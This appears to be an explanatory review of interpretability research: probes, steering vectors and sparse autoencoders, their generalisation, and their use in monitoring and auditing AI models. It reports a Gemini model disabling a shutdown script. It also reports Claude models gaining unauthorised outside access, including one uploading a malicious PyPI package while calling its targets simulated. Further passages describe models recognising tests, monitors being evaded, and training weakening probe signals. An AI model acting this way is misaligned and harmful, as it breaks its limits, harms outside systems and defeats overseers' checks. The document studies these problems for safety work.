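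The best way to combine information across tokens depends on the concept being detected. In the work on high-stakes conversations, probes that used averages or attention did best, and those that relied on a peak score did worse on most datasets. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a few tokens can reveal a request for a cyberattack.

Changes of style can harm a probe's accuracy as much as changes of length. Kumar added instructions to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a poet's or an academic's. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the deception probe's average AUC fell from nearly 1 to 0.485. A probe trained on data that included four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the drop.

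But the second experiment also used a different layer of the model. At that layer, a probe trained without any extra styles averaged an AUC of 0.921 on the same four. Varied training data thus improved the AUC by about 0.06, and the change of layer may explain much of the remaining improvement. It is unclear whether the better probe detects deception or only a more robust trace of the instruction to deceive.

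### Steering that works on average

A steering vector can fail on some inputs even when nothing about the data has changed. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested difference-in-means vectors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. It measured how steering changed the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other answer. The average change can be positive even if steering lowers this difference on some questions. For example, changes of 2, 2 and −1 average to 1. On several datasets, steering lowered the difference on almost half of the questions.

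In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on Llama-2-7B again, using 36 of these datasets and seven formats for the training prompts. With every format, steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions (3 to 50%, depending on the dataset). The model may still choose the desired answer in those cases, because that option can still have the higher logit.

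Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict successful steering. The first is agreement between examples. Each pair of answers gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. For example, differences of (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2) have the same average as (2, 3) and (2, −3), but the first two point almost exactly along the average, while the other two each have a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with it. Vectors built from consistent differences had larger effects and fewer reversals. The second is separation, or how little the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap along the vector.

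A developer can compute both before steering anything and use them to reject unpromising vectors with little effort. The evidence for them comes from one old model and multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes predicting whether a behaviour can be steered from its description alone as a long-term aspiration.

Some of the variation came from whether the desired answer was labelled "A" or "B", which has nothing to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the two labels in the training data, yet some vectors still worked much better with one than the other. They also added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less strongly on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred better between prompts under which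 the unsteered model behaved similarly. This limits their usefulness, because developers often want to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

One response is to choose a steering direction for each input. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the activations for desired and undesired behaviour into clusters, pairs undesired clusters with desired ones, and steers each input along the direction that best suits its activation. Suppose that undesired activations cluster at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and desired ones at (0, 2) and (6, 0). The difference in means is (1, 1), and steering along it takes neither undesired cluster to a desired one. Pairing the clusters gives the directions (0, 2) and (2, 0), each of which takes one undesired cluster to its desired counterpart.

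Across six open-weight models, this method scored an average of 9.9% higher than the best fixed method on a combined measure of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA. The score doesn't show how many individual answers became worse, so it is unclear whether the method reduces reversals.

A direction that works well for detection may be a poor choice for steering. Ying and colleagues found a general direction that could be used to detect truth across all their datasets, but steering with it made performance slightly worse. Steering with directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers.

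### A new or retrained model

A probe's weights fit only one layer of one model. A different model has different coordinates, and often a different number of them, so researchers have to recompute the probe or steering vector and choose the layer again. Kumar tested four Gemma 3 models, which share an architecture, and found that the best layer for a deception probe was 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% of the way through the network, in order of model size. Even these figures are unreliable, because the best layer moved across most of the network when Kumar resampled the data.

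The choice of training examples carries over better between models. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same datasets gave effective vectors in Llama-2 and Qwen-1.5. Bodin and colleagues compared seven safety datasets in Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The same three gave the best refusal vectors in both models, and the same one gave the worst. They recommend using examples from the model's own fine-tuning data, which generally did well, but a dataset from outside Tülu's training mixture came second in both models.

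Training a probe with the same method in a different model may not give the same result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe detected sandbagging well in Llama-3.3-70B, but the version that Natarajan and colleagues trained in Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.518, close to chance. The two models also gave different answers for the probes to classify, so differences in their activations may not fully explain the gap.

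An old probe still runs on a fine-tuned model because the architecture is unchanged, but its scores may no longer mean the same thing. Ying and colleagues trained new probes for base models and for their chat versions. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Training a model to be an assistant had moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods in activation space. A developer who tested such a probe only on the base model would overestimate how well a probe trained the same way works on the chat version.

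A probe's threshold may stop working after fine-tuning, even if its direction still separates harmful from harmless requests. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same amount along that direction, as constant steering does, the AUC stays the same but more harmless requests exceed the old threshold. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms again after each round of training, even when the AUC has not changed.

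### Training against the monitor

If developers use a probe's scores to train the model, the training may also weaken the signal that the probe detects without removing the behaviour. Kumar cites research in which a probe's performance fell to chance in this way. Developers could train a new probe on the changed model, but if that probe failed too, they would need another kind of evidence.

Users who try to evade a monitor create a similar problem without changing the model. The Gemini probe with the ten-token window missed 9% of plain short attacks but 42% of disguised ones. McKenzie and colleagues warn against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

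### Tests for a claim of generalisation

Any such test needs correct labels, which are especially hard to get for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently call honest or deceptive. Kumar's data illustrate the problem, since an instruction to lie did not always produce a lie. With that caveat, a claim that a probe or steering vector generalises should come with:

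- separate results for several datasets that played no part in training, because a good average can include a dataset where the probe does worse than chance;
- the false-alarm rate at the threshold that developers will use, on ordinary inputs of realistic length and style;
- a control that separates the behaviour from its usual cues, such as cases where the model received an instruction to lie but told the truth;
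- for steering, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, alongside the average effect;
- a repetition of the whole recipe on another model, and a test of the old probe or vector, without refitting, on a later version of the same model;
- if developers trained the model against a monitor, a check with a second monitor that they kept out of the training.

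## Do these methods beat simpler ones, and who uses them?

A linear probe requires labelled examples and access to activations, which a prompt doesn't. An SAE or a circuit takes much more work to produce. That work is worthwhile for a developer only if it lets them do something that probes and prompts can't, and several groups have tested this since 2025.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

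Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then tried to use them for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025. They had expected SAEs to help most when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every coordinate of an activation, including those that reflect incidental patterns in the data. A sparse probe uses only k of the SAE's features:

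s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + b

If a few features represent danger, violence and similar concepts, a small k should leave the probe little room to learn anything else.

The training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests and turned some alarming texts into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words a text contained. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used disguises and harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

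The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Sparse probes with up to about 20 features became nearly perfect on familiar data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAEs also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions instead of the original activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data.

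Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. If it were spread over forty features, for example, a probe limited to five would keep the five that best separated the training prompts and could miss new prompts that activated the others, even with a perfect SAE. Alternatively, this SAE may have lacked the right features or represented incidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones.

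The comparison was unlikely to show an advantage for SAEs. The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, and the researchers had already used SAE features to clean the data for both methods. In an early version, only Alpaca contained questions, and one of the features that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new data.

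In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader comparison. They tested SAE probes on a wide variety of datasets under difficult conditions, such as training data with many wrong labels. SAE probes outperformed the other methods on some datasets, but not consistently. Adding SAE probes to a group of ordinary probes also did not reliably improve the group, as it should have if SAE probes detected something the other methods missed.

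In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they repeatedly saw encouraging results for SAEs, but the advantage disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain this.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent. However, Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic researchers found a small advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology when they took each feature's highest value across the prompt, which picks up evidence scattered through a long text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique did not consistently beat probes with their own attention mechanism.

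These results may arise partly because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features. For example, if two concepts usually occur together, a single dictionary entry for the pair can rebuild most activations without representing either concept separately. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Features in a real model may be easier or harder to recover than these.

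### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

SAEs have also done poorly as a source of steering vectors. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, points out that SAEs do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark used to compare steering with prompting.

Prompting and fine-tuning have also been strong alternatives in safety applications. Prompting defended against multi-turn attacks about as well as O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature, and reduced reward hacking about as much as Meek and colleagues' activation capping. A little fine-tuning on secure code realigned OpenAI's misaligned model. In code review, Wiryadi's probes clearly beat prompting when the model wrote out its verdict, but it is uncertain whether they did when the verdict was taken from the model's answer probabilities.

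Steering has a clearer advantage when prompting would undermine the test. A developer may want to know how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test, but telling the model that the situation is real could make it more suspicious. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, and the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. When Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The steering only partly removed the awareness, so the rate could be higher if the model did not suspect a test at all.

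This is the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team published at the end of 2025. The steering vector was simple, and SAEs did not produce a better one, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts. The audit therefore supports using activations but gives little support to the more elaborate ways of analysing them.

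### When nobody knows what to look for

Most of the current case for SAEs is that they don't require someone to choose a target, as probes, prompts and steering vectors do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but recommends building a dataset instead once there is a definite concept to study. Researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, to extract a hidden goal, and to detect signs of planning.

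OpenAI's toxic-persona feature is a good example of such a discovery, because a researcher training a probe for insecure code would have had little reason to look for quotations from morally questionable characters. Other researchers have used SAEs to find misaligned features in a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer, and to remove bias from classifiers. SAE features also worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues call these results promising but note that each concerns a single example and that the comparisons with simpler methods vary in rigour.

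Simpler methods can also lead to discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found incidental patterns in datasets by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest, much as Smith and colleagues had found the question marks with an SAE. In Anthropic's auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5, a simple search of the pre-training documents made natural language autoencoders (NLAs) unnecessary. Unsupervised tools are most useful when an investigator has no hypothesis and no access to revealing training data.

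### How much understanding to aim for

Because of its results, Google DeepMind's team no longer aims mainly to reverse-engineer whole networks. In the pragmatic programme, researchers start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a measurable "proxy task" on which success would be evidence of progress. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail.

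The team's work can differ greatly from traditional interpretability. Its investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, never required examining the model's activations. The model was solving math problems in a setting where it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by incompatible instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

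The main argument for proxy tasks comes from the team's experience. For months, it had measured progress on SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The measure improved, but the researchers say this taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. Testing SAEs on harmful intent gave a much clearer answer.

Critics worry about what such tests leave out. One reader of the post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by predicting its applications. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do, but they argue that too many researchers already prefer it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when interpretability has to compete with black-box methods on a metric, work that scores well survives whether or not it produces understanding.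 But a proxy task can measure understanding. In an auditing game, for example, investigators succeed only if they find out what a model is hiding.

Anthropic has continued with more ambitious work, such as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced circuits in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in a variety of contexts. Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe SAEs as a valuable tool and introduce a new version. Another update, from May, reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. If that holds up, it would be a practical benefit of knowing the mechanism, because Yan and Yao found that a component's probe accuracy hardly predicts its causal effect.

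The two programmes overlap. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey prefers to explore a model freely until he understands an odd behaviour, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that networks are much easier to read than either programme assumes. He reconsidered a famous neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2020 paper, he and his co-authors described it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables but not to a snail's shell. He told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying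 the model, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

He has made similar claims about language models. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The figure was close to 90% in a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, but that study counted "poles", which apparently treat a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. If he is right, researchers may be able to read many neurons directly and would need SAEs less.

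With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the 70% depends mostly on what counts as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still mix concepts. A broad enough description can fit almost any set of examples, so a stricter test would have people use each description to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

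Auditors might miss deception even if they could interpret individual neurons. Nanda points out that a neuron for pointed objects might have a different, dangerous role when it is active together with one for socks. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had already argued that researchers lack the reliable examples of deception they need to measure how often a detector fails. On this view, researchers can use activations as evidence about a model's motives but not as proof that it is honest.

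### Investigating the 2026 incidents

Anthropic has used activations to audit several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 before their release. In September 2026, it also described using activations to investigate real harm. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

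In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic relied on such statements to suggest that the models believed their targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis.

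Much of the new evidence came from black-box experiments. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly judged them real in only 1% of cases. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real, but acted much as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

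The researchers then used two tools to look for unstated doubts in the activations. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a collection of texts. When Mythos 5 was calling its environment simulated, activations resembled the averages for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The second tool was an NLA. Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated in connection with 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real.

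The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signal appears when a model really is in a simulation. As in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's output may also be its own inference from what the activations contained. That is plausible here because separate copies of Mythos 5 identified most of the material as real.

NLA descriptions also suggested that some of the models' answers to follow-up questions were rationalisations, but such cases were rare. For Mythos 5, this signal was stable in 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe what the text says.

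In another model involved in the incidents, the signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but continued with its task. The signal did not appear in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If the comparison group was the 15 other answers to the same question, this absence means little, because a signal that appears at a rate of 10 in 210 would be missing from all 15 answers about half of the time.

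Anthropic calls the evidence from activations weak and says it most trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. But a new Anthropic monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This is a good reason to develop evidence that does not depend on what a model writes, even if the current tools are not yet reliable enough.

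Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can assess Anthropic's reading of the chain of thought, but they can't reproduce the activations from the transcript alone. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, which evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Independent researchers have tested NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models and found that most of the specific claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported. The negative results on SAEs are easier to verify, because Gemma 2 and the team's original SAEs for it are public.

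### Live monitoring

A live monitor has to process every conversation with little compute, which favours simple methods. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes detected harmful intent and expected developers to find many uses for them in monitoring. Google DeepMind has gone furthest towards using probes this way, with the cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues designed for production use in Gemini. Those probes do not depend on a circuit or an SAE.

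Anthropic's commercial models run with classifiers that look for cyberattacks, but the models in the four incidents ran without them, as is usual in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The classifiers that screen autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. These results show that live monitoring could have stopped the attacks, but they don't show that monitoring needs access to activations, because a classifier can read text, activations or both. The results also come from Anthropic's own tests on incidents it already knew about, and they don't show how often the classifiers would interrupt legitimate work.
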